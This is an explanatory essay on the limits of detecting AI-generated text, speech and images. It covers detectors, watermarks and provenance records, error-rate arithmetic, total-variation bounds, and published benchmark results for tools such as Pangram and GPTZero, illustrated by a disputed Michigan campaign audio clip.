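# Is detecting AI-generated content a losing game in the long run?

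## Three ways to tell where content came from, and how their errors are counted

AI-content detection means determining whether a person or an AI system made a given text, recording, image or video. It now matters to schools, newsrooms, platforms and courts because people can no longer reliably recognize AI material unaided. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants correctly identified AI-generated images 62% of the time. It also cites a voice-cloning system that needs about three seconds of a person's speech.

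Engineers have developed three main technical ways to tell where content came from. A detector examines only the content itself, searching for traces that generators leave by accident. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator deliberately adds to its output and that a matching tool can find. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file to show how, when and with what tool someone made or edited it. Sceptics call the whole effort a losing game because generators keep improving, and a perfect imitation of human work would leave a detector nothing to find.

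### A disputed recording

A 25-second voice clip from Michigan shows how the approaches differ. The speaker says the entire purpose of his campaign is to keep America supporting Israel. Someone posted the clip to a Reddit forum in November 2025 as the voice of Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator running for Congress. A primary opponent reposted it in July 2026, and an advocacy group's later post drew about 1.5 million views. Moss called the clip a fake. The opponent replied that "a simple audio analysis" would confirm the voice was Moss's, as quoted in NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’* (2026).

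Goodwin (2026), in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*, reports that two specialists examined the clip and neither could authenticate it, that is, establish that it was what the people presenting it said it was. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the detection company GetReal Security, ran the company's detector and found no evidence of AI generation. He also heard no sign of splicing, and the file's metadata suggested an iPhone recording. Henk van Ess, an investigator, tried a commercial detector called Hive, which did not flag the clip. He added that ElevenLabs, a leading voice-generation company, said its tool had not made it. Neither specialist compared the voice biometrically with Moss's, and who recorded the clip is still not publicly known.

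The detector results concern only the sound. They mean the clip did not resemble synthetic speech as those two detectors model it. Either a genuine recording or speech from a generator the detectors handle badly would produce that result.

A watermark reader looks for a planted pattern and ignores accidental traces. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), detectors work against AI companies because they depend on imperfections in the companies' models, while watermarks work only if the companies take part. The watermark reader returns a p-value, the probability of finding a pattern at least that strong in unmarked content. ElevenLabs' answer about the Moss clip, however the company arrived at it, was as narrow as a watermark reading because it covered only one company's tool.

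A provenance check examines a file's signed history rather than its sound. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how this works under the main open standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). The recorder or editing program attaches a statement of where the file came from and what happened to it, then signs the statement cryptographically, so that tampering breaks the signature. The metadata that pointed Farid to an iPhone were presumably unsigned, as metadata usually are, and anyone can edit unsigned metadata. Even a valid signature does not prove that the content is true, and the signed statement is only as reliable as the signer.

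*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates three tasks that people tend to confuse. Classification judges whether a text looks more like human or machine writing, attribution traces it to whatever process made it, and certification vouches that a given person wrote it in given circumstances. Schnell warns that confusing them can turn "statistical resemblance into an accusation about a person". This applies to speech too. The specialists classified the Moss clip, but the public argument was about whether Moss had said those words. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on the company's image watermark, similarly notes that even a reliable detector would not necessarily establish where an item came from.

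### When the search finds nothing

Finding a watermark is usually strong evidence that an item is AI-generated, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is genuine, though people often treat it as proof. OpenAI tells developers that a "not_detected" result from its checking tool does not rule out another company's model. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company announced watermarking for its audio on 31 July 2026, eight months after the Moss clip appeared, so finding no watermark in the clip would not have ruled out even OpenAI's own models. Someone who runs a downloadable model on a home computer can also produce unmarked files, because no company controls the process.

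Marks can also be missing from content that did come from a participating generator. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists very simple images and very small edits among the cases where its watermark may not show up. Signed metadata are even more fragile, since editing, converting or just sharing a file can remove them. Plenty of genuine material never had a record, and Young and colleagues worry that the public will come to distrust it for that reason. They also describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone manipulates the signals so that authentic content looks synthetic or vice versa.

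### How to count the errors

Most detectors produce a score. To turn the score into a verdict, the user picks a decision threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose that an institution checks 1,000 recordings, of which 100 are AI-generated and 900 genuine, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 45 | 855 | 900 |
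| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated items that the detector labels as AI-generated, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it labels as AI-generated, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of AI-generated items among everything checked, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

The likelihood ratio measures how far a finding should move someone's opinion. It is the probability of the finding if the item is AI-generated, divided by its probability if the item is genuine. For a flag, that is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Before the check, the odds that a recording was AI-generated were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 18 gives 2 to 1, which matches the 90 AI-generated and 45 genuine items flagged in the table. With a lower base rate, the odds after a flag from the same detector would be lower.

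A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a clip is genuine. Suppose that 30% of the AI-generated clips in circulation carry a readable watermark and no genuine clip does. Finding no watermark then has a likelihood ratio of 70% divided by 100%, or 0.7, which lowers the odds that a clip is AI-generated by only 30%.

Commercial tools typically display none of these quantities. Schnell gives the example of an essay marked "98% AI-generated" and points out that the figure could be a rescaled model score, a percentile, or the estimated fraction of sentences that look AI-written. Most readers will take it for the probability that the essay came from AI, which nobody can calculate without assuming a base rate.

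Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the true positive rate. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random AI item above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Researchers like the AUROC because it does not depend on a choice of threshold, but this is a serious defect for an institution that must rarely accuse anyone falsely. The part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 1% takes up one hundredth of the graph's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught nothing at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) criticises the measure for giving full weight to false positive rates that nobody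 would tolerate in use, and proposes a weighted version in which a point at a 5% false positive rate counts half as much as one at zero.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and had four small open-weight language models either write a comparable text from scratch or rewrite the human one. FastDetectGPT, a well-known detector based on how predictable a text is to a language model, had an AUROC of 0.990 on the texts written from scratch and 0.874 on the rewritten ones. With the false positive rate held at 1%, its true positive rate fell much further, from 91.2% to 30.8%. In a pile of 1,000 texts like the one above, it would wrongly flag 9 human texts in either case, but would catch 91 of the 100 AI texts if they were written from scratch and only 31 if they were rewritten. The true positive rate of Binoculars, a related detector, fell from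 93.5% to 15.1%.

### What counts as AI-generated

It is unclear whether a detector should flag those rewritten texts, because a person supplied the content and a model only the wording. Perrone and Romano count them as AI, so a detector that passes one has missed it. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) counts similar texts as human. Its test compares 936 human drafts, edited by an AI to different degrees, with 936 texts that an AI wrote outright. The paper's own detector scored an AUROC of 0.935 when the drafts were untouched and 0.777 when the AI had changed 60–80% of them. At a 5% false positive rate, its true positive rate fell from 79% to 52%. Neither study is wrong, but they define AI text differently, so classifying an AI-polished human draft as human is an error in the first and correct in the second.

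Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the definition of AI text matters. They had 99 people write short texts, some alone and some with a language model, in an editor that logged every edit and prompt. On average, about half of each text came from the AI, and human and AI passages alternated about 23 times. Labeling such a document as AI or human requires a stated cut-off, the minimum share of AI words that makes the whole document count as AI. Many benchmarks don't state one. In two widely used benchmarks, the cut-off is effectively zero because every document is labeled AI, including some with no AI words.

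The team then kept the same texts and detector but changed which sentences counted as AI. When every AI-written sentence counted as AI, the commercial detector GPTZero wrongly flagged 18% of the sentences that counted as human. When the rule allowed AI help with polishing the language, so that polished sentences counted as human too, it wrongly flagged 54%. Both figures are probably too high, because the team counted it as an error when GPTZero left a sentence unclassified. GPTZero has no access to the prompt, so it has no direct way to tell permitted polishing from forbidden ghostwriting.

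Mixed texts also arise when people edit AI writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that human editing harms detection more than switching to a different generator does. In one set of about 6,500 texts, expert editors made AI writing harder to detect, but texts that another model had edited still did not pass as human.

Recordings have the same problem. In 2024, investigators near Baltimore sent two forensic experts a recording that seemed to capture a school principal. ABC 17 News reported that one expert found traces of AI-generated content that a person had edited afterwards, adding background noise for realism, while the other thought someone had spliced several recordings together. Neither "AI" nor "genuine" alone would have described the file well.

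Some tools now give more detailed results. *MixDetect* (2026) describes recent detectors that treat AI-edited text as a third category, and one that estimates the degree of editing. Google's watermark reader can report, for example, that a video has a watermark in its audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in its images. OpenAI describes a positive result as a sign that one of its tools "likely processed" the file, which would cover a human recording that someone had only cleaned up. These distinctions are easily lost when results reach the public, and *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) objects to platforms turning such a signal into a simple "AI-generated" label on work that a person and a model made together.

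### Four claims in one

People who say that detection is a losing game may mean any of the following:

- The best possible detector gets worse. As AI output comes closer to human output, the two overlap more, and the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two sources assign to any event, caps what any detector can achieve.
- Actual detectors fall behind new generators, however good a detector could be in principle.
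- Watermarks and provenance records get lost, or people strip them out or use generators that never add them.
- The errors that remain are too many for institutions to act on the results.

One of these claims can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. The best possible detector might be nearly perfect on a minute of speech while every product on the market misses speech from a voice model released last month. Showing that someone can remove a watermark from an image has no bearing on the limits of detectors, which don't rely on the watermark. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged watermarks, metadata and detectors all useful and all vulnerable to deliberate tampering. That supports the claim about lost marks but has no bearing on the theoretical limit.

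Whether the remaining errors are too many depends on whom they affect. A platform that only wants to slow down spam can tolerate a false positive rate that would be indefensible in a student's misconduct hearing. Courts are the hardest setting. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could challenge US courts, though few cases have come to light, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

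## The mathematical limit on any detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known mathematical form of the claim that even the best possible detector gets worse as AI output approaches human output. The theorem is an inequality that is easy to derive and applies to speech and images as much as to text. Most later disagreement has been about whether its conditions hold in practice.

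### From distance to error rates

Schnell suggests picturing two lotteries over all possible items. For recordings, the human lottery H assigns each one the probability that genuine speech would produce it, and the machine lottery M assigns the probability that a generator would. H can represent everyone's speech or one person's, and M can represent a general voice model or a clone of that person's voice.

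A detector, however it works, flags some recordings and passes the rest. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that it flags a draw from M, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it flags a draw from H. A flag is an event like any other, and TV caps the difference between the two lotteries for every event, so the gap between the two rates can't be larger than TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

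This argument doesn't depend on the detector's design, training data or computing power, so it covers future detectors too. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a detector reaches the limit if it flags exactly those items that M produces at least as often as H does. Nobody can build this ideal detector for real speech or writing, because nobody knows the two sets of probabilities. If AI and human items are equally common, the ideal detector's average error is (1 − TV)/2, or 40% at a TV of 0.2. The error is zero only at a TV of 1, when the two sources have no possible items in common.

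The cap on the AUROC follows from a drawing. On a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, the limit is a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees. It reaches the top when the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The area that no detector can reach is the triangle above the line. Both of its short sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and the rest of the square is the cap:

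AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Catching 90% of AI items while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a total variation distance of at least 0.89 between the two sources. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that even an overlap of just over 11% makes this impossible.

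All of these figures are ceilings that even the ideal detector may not reach. With a TV of 0.2, its AUROC may be from 0.60 to 0.68, depending on how the differences are spread over the items. It reaches 0.68 only if a fifth of AI items could never have come from a human, a fifth of human items could never have come from an AI, and both sources are equally likely to produce each of the remaining items. Chakraborty and colleagues assume the ideal detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, which makes some of their AUROC formulas slightly too optimistic.

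Even when TV is small, there can be strong evidence about a particular item. Suppose that a voice generator leaves a certain glitch in one clip out of ten, that genuine speech contains it once in 10,000 clips, and that the two sources are otherwise identical. TV is then only about 0.1, and any detector will miss most of the fakes. But a clip with the glitch has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A detector that looks for the glitch would be nearly useless to a platform trying to catch most fakes, but it might be very useful to a court examining a clip that has the glitch. Complete certainty would require that no human could have produced the item, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose.

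### Why failed detectors prove little

Since TV must be at least TPR − FPR, any detector test gives a lower bound on the distance. In the experiment by Perrone and Romano, FastDetectGPT's results imply a TV of at least about 0.90 between human texts and those that models wrote from scratch, but only at least about 0.30 for the rewritten texts. The true value for the rewritten texts could be 0.35 or 0.95, because a better detector might find differences that this one missed.

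*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) makes the same point about accuracy. If a detector is right a share *a* of the time on equal numbers of human and AI items, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. We can't infer anything about TV from an accuracy near 50% unless we can argue that the detector is close to ideal. So the failure of many detectors can't establish that detection is impossible.

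Writers often cite the theorem without its condition. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) puts the theorem in a chapter on the "impossibility of perfect detection" and gives the case where TV is below 0.2. It later reports a 2025 experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer in which five people who often used language models for writing judged 300 nonfiction articles. Their majority vote was wrong on one. If half the articles were AI-written, that accuracy of 99.7% implies a TV of about 0.99, or at least 0.96 after allowing for chance in a sample of that size. For whole articles by the models of that time, such as GPT-4o, the distributions of human and AI text barely overlapped.

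### Many items from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied to the impossibility argument by giving the detector more than one sample. In their example, a Twitter account is run by either a person or a bot, and the detector can examine many of its posts even if a single post reveals almost nothing.

By the definition of TV, there is a set of texts, A, that the person writes with some probability *p* and the bot with probability *p* + TV. Among *n* independent posts, the average number in A is therefore *pn* for the person and (*p* + TV)*n* for the bot. The detector counts the posts in A and calls the account a bot if the count is above the midpoint between these two averages.

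This rule fails only when a count strays from its average by at least *n*·TV/2. Chernoff's bound, a standard result about sums of independent events, limits the probability of that to exp(−*n*·TV²/2). The limit applies to false positives and to missed bots alike. The true positive rate of the rule therefore exceeds its false positive rate by at least 1 − 2exp(−*n*·TV²/2). Since no rule can achieve a gap larger than the distance between the two sources, the distance for the whole batch must be at least that large:

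TV for *n* items ≥ 1 − 2exp(−*n*·TV²/2)

With a TV of 0.2 per post, the exponent is −0.02*n*. The bound on the batch distance reaches 0.89 when exp(−0.02*n*) is at most 0.055, which takes 146 posts. The counting rule then has error rates of at most 5.4% in each direction. Meeting the 1% false positive rate from the table takes a higher threshold and 168 posts, which also guarantee a 90% true positive rate. So an account can be easy to classify even though no detector could classify its individual posts with an AUROC above 0.68.

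The number of posts needed rises with the inverse square of the distance. At a TV of 0.1 per post the formula gives 581 posts, and at 0.02 about 14,500. The formula can also overstate the number needed. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) bounds the distance from above as well as from below, using coupling, which pairs each bot post with a human post so that the two match word for word as often as possible. At a TV of 0.2, they match 80% of the time. In a batch of nine pairs, all nine match with probability 0.8⁹, about 13%, and no detector can tell identical batches apart. The distance for nine posts is therefore at most 0.87. At a TV of 0.2, then, reaching 0.89 takes between 10 and 146 posts, depending on how the bot and human posts differ.

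The counting rule also assumes that someone knows the set A. A real detector has to estimate it, and a poor estimate shrinks the margin and increases the number of samples needed. Chakraborty and colleagues do have some evidence that ordinary detectors benefit from more samples. In a test on news and Wikipedia passages, a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 when judging one text and 0.97 when judging two from the same source.

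They also estimated the ideal detector's AUROC from the frequencies of word sequences, and it rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. This result is weaker because, with a few hundred passages, most six-word sequences occur only once, so two sets of purely human text would also have looked very different by this measure.

### When more items don't help

The argument assumes that the items are independent and come from a single source. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts, and the number required rises with the strength of the dependence. In the extreme case, an account that posts the same message 146 times has provided one item. Real accounts fall between that case and full independence, because their posts share topics, habits and perhaps a prompt. If a bot writes only half of an account's posts and a person writes the rest, the distance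 per post is halved and the number of posts needed is about four times as large.

None of this helps with a single disputed recording. For one item with a TV of 0.2, the formula gives a distance of at least −0.96, which is uninformative because a distance is never negative. The source of the Jeremy Moss clip is unknown, so nobody can ask it for another 145 recordings. Cutting the 25-second clip into 25 pieces doesn't help either, because the distance for the whole clip already includes everything in the pieces. The pieces also share a speaker, a room and a microphone, so they aren't independent samples.

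Genuine speeches by Moss would still help an examiner estimate H more accurately by showing what his voice is like, but they are not further draws from the disputed source. More clips from the person who posted the recording would count as further draws only if the same process had produced them.

### Longer texts and longer recordings

One item can hold more evidence if it is longer. The usual way to calculate this is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for items drawn from one of the sources. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is convenient because it adds up. The KL between two sources of text is the sum of the average gaps at each token, meaning each word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Pinsker's inequality then converts KL into a limit on TV:

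TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If the gap is 0.001 nats per token, each token shifts the odds by about a tenth of a percent on average. Over 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, KL is 0.1 and TV is at most 0.22. Over 1,000 tokens, KL is 1 and TV is at most 0.71. Catching 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, which the inequality rules out for texts shorter than about 1,600 tokens. At 2,000 tokens the limit reaches 1 and no longer restricts detection.

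Pinsker's inequality can show that a text is too short, but it doesn't guarantee that a longer one is long enough. If the evidence builds up in many small, roughly independent steps, the total variation distance would be about 0.18 at 100 tokens and 0.52 at 1,000, and would reach 0.89 at about 5,100.

Schnell adds that a longer text never makes the ideal detector worse but may not bring it close to certainty. If a generator copies a human text word for word half the time, the total variation distance between its output and human text can't exceed 0.5 at any length, because no detector can distinguish the copies from human text.

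Detectors have an advantage with recordings because digital speech often has 16,000 samples a second, or 400,000 in a clip as long as the Moss recording. If a generator's output differed from real speech by one hundred-thousandth of a nat per sample (an invented figure), the total would be 4 nats, and Pinsker's inequality would not limit the detector's accuracy. A detector may therefore be able to reach higher accuracy on 25 seconds of raw sound than on several pages of text, provided that the file still contains the fine detail.

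For images, Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on TV in *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* They hide part of an image and have a generator fill it in, on the hypothesis that the generator gives a higher probability to the missing parts of its own images than to those of real ones. If such a gap exists, TV is at least the gap divided by the largest log-probability, in absolute value, that the model gives to any completion. That divisor can be enormous for images, so the bound may be tiny.

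### Compression, re-recording and context

Few disputed recordings reach a specialist exactly as the microphone captured them. People send them through messaging apps, upload them, or play them aloud and record them again. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same processing to genuine and AI recordings can't increase the TV between them, so it can't raise the limit on detection.

The proof is short. Anyone with the original recordings could compress them and run the best detector for compressed copies, with exactly the same accuracy. The best detector for the originals is therefore at least as good. Enhancement software can't recover the lost distance, because enhancement is just more processing.

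The inequality concerns the ideal detector, but a real detector is far from ideal and may well improve after a processing step such as evening out the volume. The inequality also assumes that fake and genuine recordings go through the same processing. If most fakes in circulation had passed through one particular app and most genuine clips had not, a detector could use the app's traces to identify fakes, but it would also flag genuine clips that had passed through the app.

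Processing only the AI text can move it closer to human text or further away. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that repeated rewriting aimed at a human target can reduce the total variation distance between the two to zero. The theorem relies on strong assumptions, mainly that human writing on every topic follows a language model's scores, adjusted by a single number that is the same for all topics. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on human text wouldn't by itself make this true. Their proof defines the worst case for detectors precisely, but it doesn't show that actual rewritten text reaches it.

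By the same logic, extra evidence never makes the best possible detector worse, and usually makes it better. A detector given a file, the phone it came from and the history of its copies can always use the file alone. A recording that has lost most of its acoustic traces may still be easy to identify as real or AI-generated if someone finds the device or a second recording of the same event.

Schnell applies this to questioning. A teacher can ask a student why they chose an example, then ask about the answer. The best series of questions maximizes the difference between the answers of a student who understands the essay and those of one who doesn't. The (1 − TV)/2 limit still applies to the resulting transcript, but the teacher now has some control over TV. Watermarks and signed records are also designed to increase TV, the former by changing M and the latter by adding to what the checker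 observes.

### Which humans?

So far, H has been a single known distribution of human writing. Garland objects that a university marking essays has no such distribution, because each student writes differently and the marker usually doesn't know how a given student writes. This would limit detectors even if generators stopped improving.

Suppose that 10% of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI output, and that a detector catches 80% of AI essays. By the basic inequality, it must wrongly flag at least 75% of the honest essays from that group. Averaged over all students, the false positive rate is at least 7.5%, even if the detector makes no mistakes about anyone else. A university that checked 10,000 honest students would make at least 750 false accusations on average.

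Garland also considers a university that promises every student a false positive rate of at most 1%. If the student whose writing is closest to AI output is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. One such student is enough to impose this limit, because the promise covers everyone and the detector has no information about who submitted an essay.

Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. To argue that they are plausible, Garland cites the high rate at which detectors in 2023 flagged essays by non-native English writers. But those are failures of particular detectors, which by Garland's own reasoning can't show that a distance is small.

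The argument does show that knowing the writer would help. Earlier submissions from the same student narrow down H, and so do known recordings of the same speaker. A state senator running for Congress has probably left many such recordings, but a private person accused on the basis of one voicemail may have left none.

### Must generators converge on human output?

All of these limits become stricter as TV falls, so the long-run argument depends on whether TV falls as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it does, and call this the core of their argument. They also admit that the true TV between text sources is extremely difficult to estimate. There are so many possible texts that no sample comes close to covering them.

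They ran two experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned to imitate an artificial language whose texts were three tokens long, so the exact TV could be computed. Larger networks imitated the language more closely. The second compared the output of four sizes of the 2019 model GPT-2 with the web text it had learned from. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and recorded only which group each token belonged to. The estimated TV fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

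That sorting is a form of processing, so by the data-processing inequality it can only hide differences. The estimates are at best a minimum for the true distance, so their fall doesn't show that the distance itself fell. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models were trained only to predict web text, while today's assistants have had a great deal of further training.

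*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the strongest version of the claim. It describes convergence on human text as the goal of training language models, and detection as "a transient phenomenon" that will last only until the models get close enough. There is good reason to think so for pretraining, the first stage of training, which minimises a loss that measures how badly the model predicts human text. That loss equals the unavoidable unpredictability of the text plus the KL between the text and the model. The unpredictability doesn't depend on the model, so on a fixed set of texts every fall in the loss is an equal fall in KL. By Pinsker's inequality, a lower KL means a lower ceiling on TV.

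The loss has been falling fast lately. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, a way of expressing the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

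This is better evidence for convergence than the GPT-2 experiment, but it also shows that the models had a large gap to close. At 0.156 a year, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months. If the figures are in nats per token, the models of early 2026 must have been at least that far from the test data, because the loss can't fall by more than the original gap. That is over a hundred times the gap of 0.001 in the length example, and with a gap that size Pinsker's inequality stops limiting a detector after about 17 tokens. Nobody knows how much of the gap is left, because nobody knows how unpredictable the text itself is. The test data were also OpenAI's own code, some of which AI may have written, so the figures are only a rough guide to essays and of little use for speech.

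There is a bigger problem with using the loss to predict the end of detection. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss describes raw pretrained models and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. It aims for useful answers, which need not be ones a typical person would have written.

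A model can therefore become much more capable without its writing getting closer to human writing. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports the hypothesis that today's detectors rely largely on statistical signatures left by post-training, and recommends that detector makers cover raw pretrained models too. The paper also mentions the common complaint that AI prose is formulaic and too polished. If the hypothesis is right, text detection depends partly on how a few companies train their models. A company that trained its assistant to write more like ordinary people might make detectors less accurate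 without making the model more capable.

Chakraborty and colleagues give two reasons why the gap between human and AI writing may persist. Someone with moderate English who uses a model to write better wants text that differs from what they would have written alone. The researchers also doubt that a model could match human writing exactly, because people's writing varies so much.

Voice cloning is a harder case for this optimism because a clone has to sound like the person, so developers have a strong reason to remove any difference a listener can hear. But the limit on detectors depends on the whole signal, including patterns that listeners don't notice and buyers have no reason to care about. Cloned speech could sound real to everyone who hears it and still be far from genuine speech in total variation distance, at least until a phone line or an upload removes the inaudible patterns.

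## How trained detectors perform on text, speech and images

Tests of detectors put a lower bound on the distance between human and AI output. They also show how much a detector's accuracy depends on its training data.

### How developers build a detector

To build a detector, developers first collect items whose origin they know. Human text is easy to find, since anything published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 almost certainly came from a person. For the AI text, developers have a range of models write on the same topics at the same length, so that the two collections differ as little as possible except in origin.

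The developers then train a classifier, usually a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language, sound or images from a much larger collection. Training adjusts the network until it scores AI items higher than human ones. Finally, the developers run the detector on human items kept out of training and choose a threshold that only a small share of those items exceed, say 1%. That rate holds for people who write or speak like those in the held-out collection, but it may be quite wrong for others.

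Accidental differences between the human and AI samples can distort a detector's results. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts published before ChatGPT with 11,250 that five recent models wrote from matching briefs. Most of the AI posts contained formatting codes for headings, bold text or lists, but Madler had extracted the human posts from archived web pages as plain text, so a classifier could have separated the two by their formatting. Madler therefore changed only the formatting of some posts and dropped the measurements that changed as a result.

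Some developers train their detectors in several rounds. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), which reports the experiment with five expert readers, gives the commercial detector Pangram as an example. Pangram's developers search for "hard negatives", human texts that are difficult for the current version to classify, and train the next version on them along with newly generated AI text.

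Other detectors need no labelled examples because they measure how predictable a text is to a language model. FastDetectGPT compares the words in the text with others that a model might have chosen in the same places. Binoculars compares how unlikely the text is under one model with how unlikely a second model's predictions are under the first. Both rely on AI text tending to stay close to a model's most probable choices.

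Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested predictability methods and trained classifiers on replies of about 140 characters. Two models wrote the replies, imitating real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. The predictability methods, Binoculars and FastDetectGPT, had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.68, while classifiers trained on similar posts reached 0.96 to 0.97. On a separate set of posts by real AI-powered Twitter bots, the trained classifiers fell to about 0.72, losing more than half of their margin over chance (0.5), and the predictability methods fell to about 0.55.

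### Text that a model wrote alone

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares three commercial text detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) with a free one, RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained on the output of its 2019 model GPT-2. Jabarian and Imas work at the University of Chicago and declare no financial interest in the results. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each one, they had four models write a passage of similar length and content. They then ran all the passages through the detectors.

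The commercial detectors separated human and AI text almost perfectly. Across all combinations of genre and model, the lowest AUROC was 0.997 for Pangram, 0.984 for OriginalityAI and 0.96 for GPTZero. RoBERTa's ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. On news articles it was below 0.5 for every model, which means RoBERTa tended to rate human articles as more AI-like than AI ones.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the commercial detectors differed more. The table gives the share of AI passages that each one missed:

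| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |

At this threshold, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

OriginalityAI missed AI passages mostly because its threshold of 0.5 was too high. It gave Claude Opus 4's passages higher scores than human ones but much lower scores than Gemini's, so many fell below the threshold. On novel excerpts by Opus 4, its AUROC was 0.9999, but the average AI score was only 0.42 above the average human score. An institution could catch many of these passages by lowering the threshold, without retraining the detector.

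Jabarian and Imas found more errors on short texts, using thresholds they tuned separately for each detector and genre. On novel excerpts, which averaged nearly 1,000 words, Pangram made no errors and GPTZero missed at most 3.2% of any model's passages. On Amazon reviews of about 80 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human texts and GPTZero 2.4%. GPTZero also missed up to 7% of AI restaurant reviews. These figures overstate every detector's accuracy, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the test texts. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a user checking a mix of texts could hardly set it that precisely.

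On passages under 50 words, Pangram still missed few AI texts in most categories, and its false positive rate stayed at or below 2.5%. The samples were small. Its worst result, a 22% miss rate on Claude Opus 4's short news passages, was apparently two misses out of nine texts. OriginalityAI did not score some passages this short, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

The results on short texts indicate that what these assistants wrote on request in 2025 was far from human text. If Pangram's true and false positive rates on these passages differ by about 0.95, TV must be at least 0.95, and by Pinsker's inequality KL must be at least 1.8 nats. Fifty words are roughly 67 tokens, so the average gap is at least 0.027 nats per token, which is 27 times the 0.001 in the earlier example, where a detector needed some 1,600 tokens.

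Jabarian and Imas also ran every AI passage through a commercial rewriting tool marketed as making AI text look human. Pangram then missed at most 5% of passages in any combination of genre and model, and none of the novels or résumés. OriginalityAI missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

### A fixed ceiling on false positives

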